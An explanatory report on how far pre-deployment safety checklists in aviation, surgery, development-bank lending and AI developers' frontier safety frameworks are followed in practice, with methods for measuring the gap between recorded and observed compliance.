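# Whether pre-deployment safety checklists are applied in practice

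## What a pre-deployment checklist is and what counts as applying it

A pre-deployment checklist is a fixed set of questions or tests that an organisation completes before it funds a project, begins an operation or releases a product. It is also called an ex-ante checklist, from the Latin for "beforehand". The list often serves as an approval gate, meaning that work may not proceed until the team passes it. An ex-post review happens afterwards. Reviewers, usually from outside the project, check the records to see whether staff did the checks and what the checks changed.

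Aviation has used such lists since at least 1920. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) cites US Air Service lists from that year and reports that a 1943 bomber's checklist was very similar in design to a modern airliner's. Other fields adopted them much later. In 2009 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends in Latin America and the Caribbean, made a scored checklist part of its loan approvals, and the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a revised surgical safety checklist. In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies on the dangers they would test for before releasing a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

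Applying the list means something different in each of these settings, because the lists do different jobs.

### Three kinds of checklist

Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 1995, described the cockpit checklist as a written document from which a crew member reads the steps instead of relying on memory. In Degani and Wiener's account, a pilot reads or hears an item, carries it out or verifies the setting, and responds with the result. The people who answer also do the work, and the decision that follows, such as whether to take off, is usually minutes away. A paper card does not show which items were completed and which were skipped, so afterwards only a witness or a recording can establish what the crew did.

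Surgical teams use their list in much the same way, at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. A coordinator, often a nurse, checks each item aloud with the colleague responsible for it. In its manual for the checklist, WHO (2009) lets this coordinator hold the team back until it has dealt with every step, and warns that doing so may irritate colleagues. Under the manual, if no working pulse oximeter (a sensor for blood oxygen) is available, the surgeon and anaesthetist should consider postponing the operation, but they may go ahead without one to save life or limb, provided the team agrees.

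An appraisal form assesses documents rather than actions. At the IDB, the team that wants the loan answers yes/no questions about its own proposal, another unit validates the answers, and the bank converts them into scores. Many of the questions concern evaluability, which is how well a project's design allows its results to be measured later. According to the bank's page on the form, IDB's *Development Effectiveness Matrix*, a proposal needs at least five points overall and in each section before the bank will consider it for approval. If a proposal falls short, a specialist helps the team reach five, so a low score usually leads to more work on the proposal rather than refusal.

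On a scored checklist, unlike a spoken one, a strong answer to one item can make up for a weak answer to another. Stufflebeam (2000), in *Guidelines for Developing Evaluation Checklists*, argues that failure on an essential item should override any total. His example is a psychological test that does well on every criterion except validity. If the test does not measure what it is supposed to measure, its other merits do not matter. The IDB's minimum for each section partly addresses this problem, but one answer can still offset another within a section.

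In a pre-deployment check, staff test a model, write up the results with evidence about safeguards, and pass the file to someone with authority to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Google's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows external deployment of a model that has reached one of the policy's danger levels only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sequence of such decisions, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public.

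A loan committee or release committee mostly sees what other people have written down, whereas a colleague in surgery can see whether the surgeon has marked the site.

### A question is not yet a standard

One item on the IDB's form reads: "Is the main problem to be solved clearly identified?" A project team can sincerely tick yes and a reviewer can sincerely tick no, because nobody has settled what "clearly" means. *Evaluability Review of Bank Projects 2009* (2010), by the bank's own Office of Evaluation and Oversight, states that checklists help people see which questions to ask but "are not a substitute for standards", which indicate what an adequate answer would be.

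The office drafted such standards a few months later, in *OVE's Proposal for Integrating Evaluability Review into the Bank's Quality Control Function* (2011). Under these guidelines, a diagnosis has to characterise the problem, trace its immediate and root causes, identify direct and indirect beneficiaries, rest on data, and explain why the situation calls for intervention. A team that writes only "rural incomes are low" has named a problem but has not met the standard, and a reviewer can use the guidelines to point to what is missing.

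The evaluators deliberately did not fully specify every question. Very specific requirements invite "teaching to the test", where teams write whatever earns the points, and the evaluators held that nobody could apply their guidelines mechanically. They wanted a panel of peers to discuss each proposal and write down its reasoning before anyone scored it.

The gap between a checklist question and the standard for answering it varies by item. "Is the pulse oximeter on the patient and functioning?" leaves little room for dispute. Whether a patient has a difficult airway is less obvious, so the surgical manual says the anaesthetist should use a valid grading method, and that a score of 3 or 4 on one common scale indicates high risk. AI policies contain some wide gaps. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, as METR quotes it, concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. OpenAI specifies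 who counts as a novice and which tools form the baseline for comparison, but deciding how much help is "meaningful" still requires judgement.

### Five questions about one release

Whether an organisation applied its checklist depends on whether staff did the check, did it before the decision, and gave an answer that reflected the evidence. It also depends on whether an unfavourable answer changed the decision and whether the rule stayed fixed.

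An invented case shows how these can differ. A company plans to release a new model on 1 June. Under its published policy, staff must first let the final version try twenty times to break into a well-defended test network. If more than 15% of the attempts succeed, the company will hold the release until it has added and tested safeguards. On 27 May an engineer marks the test complete, and on 28 May the safety committee approves the release.

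The logs show that only twelve of the twenty attempts ran, because the other eight crashed at the start. The company recorded the whole test as done, so recorded completion is 100%. An observer reading the logs would put observed completion at 60%.

On 30 May the engineer reruns the eight missing attempts. The whole test is now complete before the release, so the company can truthfully say it tested the model "before release", even though the committee had already decided by then. Such dates matter a lot, but outsiders often learn only the date of publication.

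The form that the committee saw gave a success rate of 10%, comfortably under the limit. The model had broken in twice in 20 attempts, but eight of those attempts had crashed, and the engineer had counted them as failures by the model. The success rate among the 12 attempts that ran was 17%, which is over the limit. This could happen without anyone lying. Independent re-scoring, in which outsiders answer the same question from the same material and compare their answers with the originals, would reveal the discrepancy.

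After the rerun, the model has succeeded in four of twenty attempts, or 20%, which is a clearly unfavourable result. The check governed the decision if the company holds the release and builds safeguards, but not if it releases on 1 June regardless. A release to a few vetted customers would fall somewhere in between, and whether it complies with the policy would depend on the policy's wording. A 5% rate would have given no evidence of whether the company applies the check, because it would have released the model either way.

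Finally, suppose that on 31 May the company raises its limit from 15% to 25%, so that the 20% result now passes. There may be an honest reason, for instance that the test network turned out to be easier than real ones. Changing a checklist is not wrong in itself, and Stufflebeam makes periodic revision the last step of good checklist design. But the timing of this change, after the result and before the release, casts doubt on it, as would any failure to disclose it.

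*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety policies, counting a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of the material changes, the developer's account of the revision did not fully identify what had changed, though a more lenient reading puts the figure at 30%. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. A weaker rule also does not show by itself that a company changed it so that a particular model could pass.

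### AI safety policies as checklists, and where the comparison strains

These policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks. In each one, an AI developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do at each level. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stated safeguards. Unlike a pilot's checklist, these documents run to many pages of prose, and a reader has to extract the individual commitments, which range from binding ("must") to barely binding ("may").

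Although they are written as prose, most of these frameworks work like approval gates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes many of their provisions as if-then commitments. The developer evaluates what the model can do, applies safeguards if the result calls for them, and then analyses the remaining risk or prepares a safety case. All five questions apply to this sequence, but less well at some companies, since METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so whether a company followed its own list is now partly a legal matter.

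The comparison with loans and operations is still loose in several ways. Surgeons and pilots check things whose importance they understand well. WHO included each item on its list because clinical evidence or expert opinion indicated that it would reduce serious harm. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have no such history. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field without stable scientific consensus, where most AI-specific risk standards predate the systems in question and some new safety practices may undermine established risk management. It also notes that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A company can therefore complete every test on its list and still miss what the model will do once customers use it.

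It can also be uncertain whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model does. Between those two statements, the correct answer on a yes/no form would have been "possibly", and a reviewer who later marks the company right or wrong has to consider what it could have known at the time. The checklist was also changing. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had come close to that threshold.

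AI developers also provide fewer cases to study. Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at a single airline, and the IDB's evaluators rated all 147 loans from one year. A leading AI developer releases a handful of major models a year, each with different abilities and often under a different version of the rules, so a completion rate across five of them is a weak statistic. Evidence about AI developers mostly has to come from close reading of individual cases, and a finding about one release may not hold for the same company's next one.

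### Is a half-used checklist better than none?

People who study these checklists disagree about the effect of not fully using them. One side argues that an unused checklist is worse than useless because it gives false assurance. The IDB's evaluators complained that the bank's form produced scores without explaining which features of a project had earned them. They also said the scores suggested far better projects than they had found in the same loan documents. Someone who saw only the score would have had less reason to look further.

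Others argue that a checklist still helps when it is used imperfectly. WHO observed that the steps on its surgical checklist were already routine in many hospitals but "rarely followed in their entirety", so getting a team to do even a few more of them is useful. It also reports that use of the checklist is associated with significantly fewer complications and deaths across diverse hospitals. However, WHO is promoting its own product, and we can't infer from this association how much a hurried or partial reading helps.

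Degani and Wiener count three air crashes within 15 months in which US investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause. In two of them, the crew took off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. Sceptics can point out that these aircraft crashed despite having a checklist on board, while defenders can reply that a crew who had read the list properly would probably have noticed the mistake. Crash reports can't settle the disagreement because they leave out every flight on which a half-attentive reading caught such a mistake.

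Much of the disagreement depends on who relies on the ticked box. When a pilot skips an item, the crew is roughly as well off as it would have been with no list, unless having one has made everybody less watchful. A loan score goes to a board whose members may never study the underlying analysis, and an AI company's statement that it completed its safety tests goes to people even further removed, the customers and regulators who cannot repeat the tests. The argument that checklists raise minimum standards is strongest when the people who answer the questions also act on the answers. The further removed the people acting on the answers are, the more likely it is that a box ticked without a real check will replace scrutiny somebody would otherwise have applied.

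## How the gap between a checklist and its use is measured

The easiest way to find out whether staff completed a checklist is to pull a sample of files and count the ticks. A paperwork audit like this can cover thousands of cases, including old ones, and it finds the forms that nobody filled in. It is weak evidence of whether the person who ticked a box had done the check, because it relies only on the tick, which came from the team under audit.

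An auditor therefore needs a second source to compare with the files. The basic measure is a subtraction:

completion gap = recorded completion − observed completion

The gap is measured in percentage points because both terms are percentages. Its size depends heavily on the source of the observed figure and on what the observer agreed to count.

### Watching the team at work

*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of measuring compliance with the surgical safety checklist at an Australian hospital. An audit of patient notes found 100% compliance, while observers who watched operations in real time found 3.5%. The hospital then replaced its paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign across the professions, coached staff, and adjusted the process in response to their feedback. Over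 four rounds of changes and five observational audits, observed compliance rose to 63%.

This is good evidence that a hospital can close much of such a gap, but weaker evidence about how, because the hospital made several changes at once and the study compares it only with its own earlier results. The paperwork audit would not have shown the improvement, because its figure was already 100% at the start.

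Records can also understate what staff do. *Surgical safety checklist compliance*, a clinical audit, covered 23 operations in its first round. Staff performed the sign-in, the pause before anaesthesia, in 65.2% of them, but 36.8% of patient files documented the checklist. (No whole number out of 23 gives 36.8%, so the auditors probably had fewer files than operations.) Staff read the sign-in aloud in 13% of operations, so the observed completion rate was 65% or 13%, depending on whether a silent check counts.

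Measured compliance also depends on whether a study counts individual items or whole checklists. Suppose a team completes each of 20 items 90% of the time, independently of the others. Average item completion is 90%, but the team completes the whole list in only about 12% of operations. Two studies could therefore report 90% and 12% compliance for identical behaviour.

The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* shows how differences in measurement make studies of checklist use hard to compare. Of its 13 compliance studies, ten used direct observation, two used patient charts and one used nurses' reports. In eight of them, teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but completion ranged from 28.4% to 85% across the studies that reported it. In the study with 85% completion, accuracy was 54%.

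Observers can rank two hospitals differently depending on what they measure. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at each of two neighbouring New Zealand hospitals. At the hospital that had been a pilot site for the WHO checklist, teams carried out the time-out, the pause before the first incision, in 99% of operations, compared with 48% at the other. But at the second hospital, the anaesthetic, surgical and nursing teams shared leading the checklist, and two or more of those teams took an active part more often than at the pilot site.

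The main advantage of direct observation over counting ticks is that a person in the room can judge how the checklist is used. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018) had independent observers in Graz, Austria, shadow all three pauses and rate compliance on a four-point scale. The drawbacks are cost, small samples, and the inability to review anything the observer missed.

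### What a camera catches

Video removes the last of these problems. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) used video of operations to check the electronic records. The operating theatre, at a Copenhagen hospital, had an OR Black Box, which records video, sound, the patient's vital signs and data from surgical equipment. It captured 47 consecutive gynaecological operations between August and October 2021. The researchers excluded one because the audio failed and another because the patient withdrew consent, which left 45.

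The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, and a nurse ticks them off on a screen. The researchers counted an item as complete only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage of the operation. By that standard, teams completed 47% of items on average, 42 points below the 89% shown in the electronic records.

The gap between video and records almost disappears when whole phases are counted. Both show the sign-in and the time-out at 100%. The sign-out, done before the patient leaves the room, was at 80% on video and 93% in the records. A hospital that monitored only whether each pause took place would have seen little wrong, even though no team was observed completing more than 72% of the items, which put the rate of perfect checklists at zero.

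Staff had done some of the missing checks silently or at another time. The video showed that they had checked the pulse oximeter and the anaesthetic machine, but they confirmed each of these aloud in only one of 45 operations. Teams counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often long before closing the wound, so only 15 of the 36 sign-outs included the count. The researchers had reason not to credit earlier counts, since an early count may no longer be right when the surgeon closes.

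Other discrepancies are harder to excuse. Teams discussed the risk of heavy blood loss in two operations and mentioned preventive antibiotics in five, but the records had each item ticked in 31. The study did not establish whether the patients received the antibiotics. So the 42 points measure how far the records overstate what teams said at the right time, which may be quite different from how much care patients missed.

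The study also shows why averages need checking case by case. The video showed a spoken check of the risk of aspiration (stomach contents entering the lungs) in 67% of operations, and the records showed a tick for it in 69%, but the two sources matched in only 58% of operations. The averages were close because ticks without a spoken check in some operations offset spoken checks without a tick in others.

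*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian study, found a gap of about the same size. It examined the time-out in 212 procedures on blood vessels between May 2021 and December 2022, in a hybrid theatre, which is an operating room with imaging equipment. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items on average, but video recordings showed that they completed 46.8%, a gap of 48.7 percentage points. The median number of items completed per procedure was 15 as reported by staff and seven as observed on video.

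These percentages come from a summary of the paper by the recording system's vendor, which benefits from evidence that written records are inaccurate. Møller and colleagues also assessed their videos at the vendor's premises in Toronto. However, the Australian hospital found a larger gap using only observers in the room.

According to *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, teams used a paper checklist in 70 procedures and an electronic one in 142. Two raters scored the videos separately and found that teams completed fewer items with the electronic version, though communication, attitude and engagement did not differ significantly. The two raters agreed well with each other, but a rater's own repeated scores agreed only moderately, so some of the uncertainty in an observed figure comes from the rater.

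### Automatic recorders and the Bedford crash

If a check leaves a physical trace, a recorder can show whether it was done, without a human rater. One example comes from an accident on 31 May 2014, when a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the pilots had left the gust lock engaged, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. Under the manufacturer's checklists, the crew should release the lock when starting the engines and afterwards move the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they go in each direction. That second step, the flight-control check, would have revealed that the lock was still engaged.

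The aircraft carried a quick access recorder, which stores a copy of the flight data on a removable card. The card held data from 176 takeoffs over the previous nine months, including the last one, all by the same two pilots. Investigators called a check complete if all three types of control surface moved from stop to stop, and partial if one or two did. They found two complete checks and 16 partial ones. Before the other 158 takeoffs, the pilots did not move any type of control surface through its full range. The board concluded that the omission was intentional and habitual.

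Other methods had missed this. Under the company's manual, pilots had to complete every checklist and could be dismissed for ignoring procedures. Safety auditors passed the company in 2010 and 2012. In the second audit they confirmed that its checklists matched the manufacturer's and that the pilots' annual simulator tests covered proper checklist use, but they watched no flights because none were scheduled. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times, several years earlier, told investigators that the captain had done a complete control check each time. The captain may have lost the habit later, or may have been more careful when flying with a stranger. The NTSB thought that even an auditor on board might not have seen how far the crew normally strayed from procedure. The evidence was accumulating on the card, but the company had no programme for reviewing flight data.

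The recorder captures movement but not what led to it. A crew that did the control check without opening the checklist would get full credit, while a surgical team in Copenhagen that checked the pulse oximeter silently got none. Because the first method counts actions and the second counts only what is said aloud, their completion rates aren't comparable.

The board also recommended that the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a US trade body, find out how unusual the Bedford crew was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check before 15.62% of flights and none of it before 2.03%. In total, 17.66% of flights did not meet the manufacturers' requirements. Incomplete checks were therefore common, although the Bedford crew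 was an extreme case.

The recorder data still required judgement, because the analysts had to decide how much movement counted as full, allowing for sensor accuracy and differences in how each aircraft was rigged. Their sample came from operators with flight-data programmes, a group NBAA put at only about 1% of business operators. Companies that volunteer to monitor their pilots probably take procedures more seriously than most, so compliance elsewhere may well be worse.

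The data cover flights before and after the accident, and they also show that the publicity achieved little. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% after it, but the rate had peaked in January 2013, so part of the decline may have come before the crash. Overall noncompliance hardly changed, averaging 17.66% up to the final accident report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months that followed.

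### How watching people changes what they do

People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Being observed normally raises checklist completion, so the measured gap is likely to be smaller than the everyday one. At the Adelaide hospital that Brown and colleagues studied, compliance was only 3.5% with an observer present, and teams are unlikely to have done better unobserved. The later figure of 63% is more doubtful, because staff may have complied partly because auditors kept returning.

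Turley and Brindle argue that a permanent camera affects behaviour less because staff gradually stop noticing it. The Copenhagen system had been running for nearly 12 months when the study took place, but staff still had to consent to being recorded, and the researchers switched the system off if anyone refused. Data that a machine collects routinely, and that nobody expects to be read, should reflect normal behaviour most closely. That advantage may fade once managers start using the data to discipline people, since staff can learn how to make the sensor record compliance.

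Researchers can estimate the effect of observation by comparing the first weeks of filming with later ones, or announced visits with unannounced ones. Where a recorder runs all the time, they can also compare days with an observer present to days without one.

### Asking the people who tick the boxes

Surveys and interviews are cheap and can reveal practices that the files don't record. Colorado hospitals reported that surgical checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey indicated inconsistent use. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) followed up with 854 direct observations in ten hospitals. In the interview study *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several health professionals said that colleagues had marked the checklist as complete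 when it was not.

Self-reports show that items are sometimes ticked without being done, and can help explain why. They are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because people forget and have reasons to present themselves well. *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018), a study of New Zealand hospitals, found that theatre staff could reliably tell good use of the checklist from poor use but rated themselves more leniently than external observers did. Self-ratings may therefore be good enough for a team to track its own progress, but not to compare its performance with an outside standard.

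### Checking the order of events

So far the measures concern whether staff did a check. Whether they did it in time is a matter of comparing dates:

lag = date of decision − date of check

A positive lag means the check finished before the approval. In the invented AI release from the previous section, the lag is one day according to the form, but the rerun finished two days after the approval, so the true lag is minus two days. An auditor should use the date the last required part finished, which may not be the date on the form.

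When there are many cases, the share with a negative lag is more useful than the average lag, because one check done a year early can offset several late ones in the average. Some files don't contain enough information to calculate the lag. The Copenhagen records, for example, listed which items the nurse had ticked but not whether the team had addressed them at the right stage.

A positive lag also doesn't establish that a check happened at a useful time. Managers may have settled on a project months before the formal vote, in which case a check in the week before the vote came too late to affect the decision. The sponge counts in Copenhagen show that a check can also come too early, because the situation may change before the decision.

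Minutes of the approval meeting can help show what the check contributed. They may record that members saw an unfavourable answer, questioned it or attached a condition to their approval. Minutes that don't mention the answer are harder to interpret, because nobody may have raised it, or members may have dealt with it beforehand and the secretary saw no need to record it. The organisation under review also writes its own minutes, often knowing that outsiders may read them.

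The most revealing use of minutes is to take each unfavourable answer and trace what happened next:

decision-change rate = unfavourable answers that changed the decision ÷ all unfavourable answers

Suppose a committee considers eight proposals that each have one unfavourable answer on the checklist. It refuses two, sends three back for redesign and approves three unchanged. The share of unfavourable answers that led to a change is five out of eight, or 63%, if redesign counts as a change, and two out of eight, or 25%, if only refusal does. A reviewer should choose the definition before opening the files, because it is easy to choose the more flattering one afterwards.

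A committee may have refused a proposal because the money had run out, so the reviewer needs some evidence that the unfavourable checklist answer was the reason. If a checklist never produces an unfavourable answer, the rate is undefined rather than zero. This could happen because the checklist is too lenient, or because it is so strict that teams abandon weak proposals before submitting them.

### What a pass tells the reader

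Readers who learn that a project passed its checklist usually want to know how likely the project is to be sound. That depends most on how often unsound projects pass.

The table compares two hypothetical checklists applied to 1,000 projects, of which 700 are sound. Both checklists pass 99% of sound projects, but the lax one also passes 95% of unsound projects, while the strict one passes 20% of them.

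| | Lax checklist | Strict checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Sound projects that pass | 693 | 693 |
| Unsound projects that pass | 285 | 60 |
| All projects that pass | 978 | 753 |
| Share of passing projects that are sound | 71% | 92% |

The last row is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For the lax checklist:

P(sound | pass) = (0.70 × 0.99) ÷ (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71

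Before seeing the result, a reader would put the chance that a given project is sound at 70%. A pass on the lax checklist raises that by less than one percentage point, while a pass on the strict one raises it by 22. This is because a pass multiplies the odds of soundness by the pass rate for sound projects divided by the pass rate for unsound ones, which is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, for the lax checklist and 0.99 ÷ 0.20, or almost 5, for the strict one.

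Failing the lax list is evidence that a project is unsound. Of the 22 projects that fail, 15 (68%) are unsound, compared with 30% of all projects. But the other 285 unsound projects pass.

### Why a high pass rate is ambiguous

A 98% pass rate alone doesn't show whether an organisation is using the strict checklist or the lax one, because in practice nobody knows in advance how many projects are sound. The lax checklist passes 97.8% of projects. The strict checklist would pass the same share if about 98.5% of the projects were sound, and 99.7% of those it passed would then be sound.

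A checklist's pass rate may rise because projects have improved or because answers have become inflated. Teams know the questions in advance, and a good checklist should lead them to fix problems before they submit anything. But teams also learn which phrases get an item approved, and reviewers who deal with the same colleagues every month may grow lenient. Real improvement and inflated answers can occur in one organisation at the same time.

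Independent re-scoring helps to separate the two. The reviewer draws a random sample of past projects, gives outsiders only the documents that were available at the time, with the original answers removed, and computes:

re-scoring gap = average original score − average outside score

At least two outsiders should score each project separately. If they differ from each other as much as from the original scorer, the question is probably too vague to have a right answer, and the gap between their scores and the original is weak evidence that the original was inflated. Reporting how often individual answers disagree is also useful because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as the aspiration item in Copenhagen shows.

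Re-scoring is most informative when it covers more than one period. Suppose the official average rises from 6 to 8.5 out of 10 over five years, and outsiders then re-score samples from the first and fifth years by the same standard. If their averages are 5.5 and 8, the gap has stayed at 0.5 and the proposals did improve. If their averages are 5.5 and 5.7, the gap has grown from 0.5 to 2.8, and most of the official improvement is score inflation. The growth of the gap matters more than its size in any one year, because outsiders may be stricter than insiders throughout.

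A serious weakness of this method is that it can't detect when a team has only learned to write a better proposal for the same mediocre project. Outsiders who read only the proposal will be just as impressed as the insiders were. Development banks' evaluators, who have re-scored loans this way, can judge whether a document supports its score but not whether the document is true. Checking its truth requires someone to visit the site, repeat the test or wait for the results.

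### Testing scores against results

If a checklist measures something important, projects with high scores should turn out better than projects with low ones. Comparing scores with outcomes is the most demanding test of a scored checklist and the slowest, since a loan may take years to show results.

Measuring whether checklist completion affects patient outcomes requires many cases. In Copenhagen, eight of the 45 patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Their teams had completed an average of 43% of sign-in items, compared with 40% across all operations, and 49% of sign-out items, compared with 57%. Eight patients are too few to conclude much from either difference. Larger studies have examined whether surgical checklists reduce deaths and complications, with conflicting results.

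Even with many cases, a useful checklist can fail to predict results. If nearly every project scores between 8 and 9, the scores vary too little to show a relationship with results. Organisations also tend to observe results only for the projects they approved, so the projects that would have gone worst may be missing from the data. Where projects with low scores get extra help, as at the Inter-American Development Bank, the help may improve them enough to remove the relationship between score and result, even though the checklist has served its purpose.

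A check's value is hardest to judge from outcomes when the disaster it guards against is rare. The Bedford pilots skipped the complete control check before 173 of their previous 175 takeoffs, and each time the aircraft took off normally. Anyone who judged the check by those results would have concluded that it made no difference. The NTSB suggests that pilots may reason similarly, giving a check less weight the longer they go without seeing it reveal a problem.

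## World Bank economic appraisals that were omitted or done after the decision

The World Bank lends mainly to governments of developing countries. Its staff appraise each project before the Bank approves a loan, and the Bank keeps records from appraisal through to completion. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects* (World Bank, 2010), the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which reviews its work separately from the managers who make the loans, used four decades of these records to examine whether staff had done the economic analysis that Bank policy required and whether it had influenced what the Bank financed.

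### What the policy required

The World Bank's 1994 policy on economic appraisal applied to every investment project. Staff had to estimate a project's costs and benefits relative to what would happen without it, discount future amounts to their present value, and compare the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. The Bank was supposed to choose the option with the highest net present value (discounted benefits minus discounted costs) and to finance nothing if even the best option had a negative value. A country that borrows at commercial rates for a project with a negative value ends up poorer.

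In practice, managers accepted an economic rate of return, the discount rate at which benefits exactly equal costs. Suppose a $10 million irrigation canal raises farm output by $1.6 million a year for 20 years, starting one year after the money is spent. Its rate of return, r, solves this equation (in millions of dollars):

10 = 1.6/(1 + r) + 1.6/(1 + r)² + … + 1.6/(1 + r)²⁰

The canal's return is about 15%, so it passes if the hurdle rate, the lowest acceptable return, is 10%. But suppose that without the canal, farmers would have dug wells and gained $0.6 million a year anyway. Then the canal adds only $1.0 million a year, and it fails because its return is 7.8%.

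The policy made one exception, for projects whose benefits staff could not express in money. Staff then had to justify the project's objectives and use cost-effectiveness analysis to show that the project was the cheapest way to achieve them. A vaccination project, for example, might compare the cost per child of using clinics with that of sending out mobile teams. The comparison shows which method is cheaper, but not whether the result is worth the money.

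### The decline in reported returns

IEG counted a project as having a cost-benefit analysis if its documents reported a rate of return, and a closer reading of the files confirmed that this indicator was reliable. By this measure, the share of projects with an analysis fell from 70% to 25%. IEG's short summary, *Fast Track Brief* (World Bank, 2010), dates the fall to between 1970 and 2008, but the full review's dates, from the early 1970s to the early 2000s, fit the data better. The Bank's database recorded appraisal returns only once a project had closed, on average seven years after it opened, so the figures by year of approval stop at 2001, when the share was about 30%.

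Much of the fall happened because the Bank changed what it financed. Staff in five sectors (agriculture, energy and mining, transport, urban development, and water) often calculated returns, while staff in education, health and most other sectors rarely did. The table compares projects that closed in 1975 with those that closed in 2007.

| | 1975 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the five sectors | 56 | 85 |
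| With a return at appraisal | 44 (79%) | 52 (61%) |
| Projects in other sectors | 9 | 109 |
| With a return at appraisal | 0 (0%) | 7 (6%) |
| Share of all projects with a return | 68% | 30% |

IEG attributed 23 points of the 37-point fall to the shift in lending towards other sectors and 15 points to less frequent analysis within the five sectors, offset by a one-point gain elsewhere. The split depends on which year's figures are used. IEG measured the decline within sectors using the 1975 mix of projects, and the effect of the shift using the 2007 reporting rates. With the years swapped, the shift accounts for about 33 points and the decline within the five sectors for about eight. Either way, the shift in lending was the larger cause, but staff also did less analysis in the sectors where it was well established.

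The shift explains the decline but does not justify it, because the policy applied to schools and clinics as well as roads. School and clinic projects should be judged by whether staff used the permitted alternative.

### Ninety-three projects without a rate of return

IEG read the completion reports of investment projects that closed in fiscal year 2008. Of 166 projects, 50 had a rate of return at both appraisal and closing, 23 had one at only one of those points, and 93 had none. The gaps were concentrated in a few sectors. All 11 environment projects and 17 of the 19 health projects lacked a rate of return, compared with five of the 27 transport projects.

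In 60 of the 93 cases, the project team left the section on efficiency blank or wrote that it did not apply. Eighteen teams cited inadequate data. Four had promised an analysis at appraisal but never carried it out, and three said the project was a response to an emergency. Nineteen provided some relevant information, but most of it was favourable and they did not try to show that it was typical. These groups overlap because some teams gave more than one reason.

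The Bank could often have collected the missing data itself, which weakens the excuse that data were unavailable. To measure a rise in incomes, for example, a team has to survey households before the project starts, and many teams did not.

Twenty-four teams said that cost-effectiveness was the right standard for their project. A cost-effectiveness analysis should set a goal and compare the cost of at least two ways of reaching it. Instead, teams reported that part of the project had come in under budget, that suppliers had bid competitively, or that costs were similar to those of other projects in the region. These are signs of careful spending, but they don't show that the team chose the right thing to buy.

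According to IEG's summary, none of the 24 projects applied the method, though one team claimed it had but did not show the results. In a chapter of the full review, IEG counts one project that appeared to use the method correctly. Either way, for nearly all these projects the exception in the policy had become a way to skip the analysis.

### Analysis after the decision

IEG interviewed 51 randomly chosen project leaders, who reported that staff usually did the cost-benefit analysis after the Bank had decided to pursue a project. Only five said the analysis carried significant weight when the Bank was identifying projects, and 18 said it did during preparation. Most (82%) said it had never been the key criterion in a funding decision.

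The project leaders were describing the decision made when managers commit to a project and staff begin designing it, which comes before the Bank's Board votes on the loan. The formal order was still correct, because the appraisal document, including any economic analysis, goes to the Board before that vote.

This evidence consists of recollections, and 51 people is a small sample for an institution with thousands of projects. However, the project leaders do not seem to have been hostile to the method, since the same share, 82%, said that cost-benefit analysis makes it possible to assess performance objectively. They objected to how the Bank used it. Four in five agreed that having an analysis in the file was sufficient when preparing a proposal, and one said that "management wants cost-benefit analysis for paperwork".

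A late analysis can mislead even if no one falsifies a figure, because the team has usually chosen a design and dropped the main alternatives by the time it begins. The analyst then assesses one project instead of comparing several. About half of the appraisals that IEG's consultants examined showed some evidence of meaningful alternatives. In the others, the alternatives were minor, such as a different type of loan for the same project.

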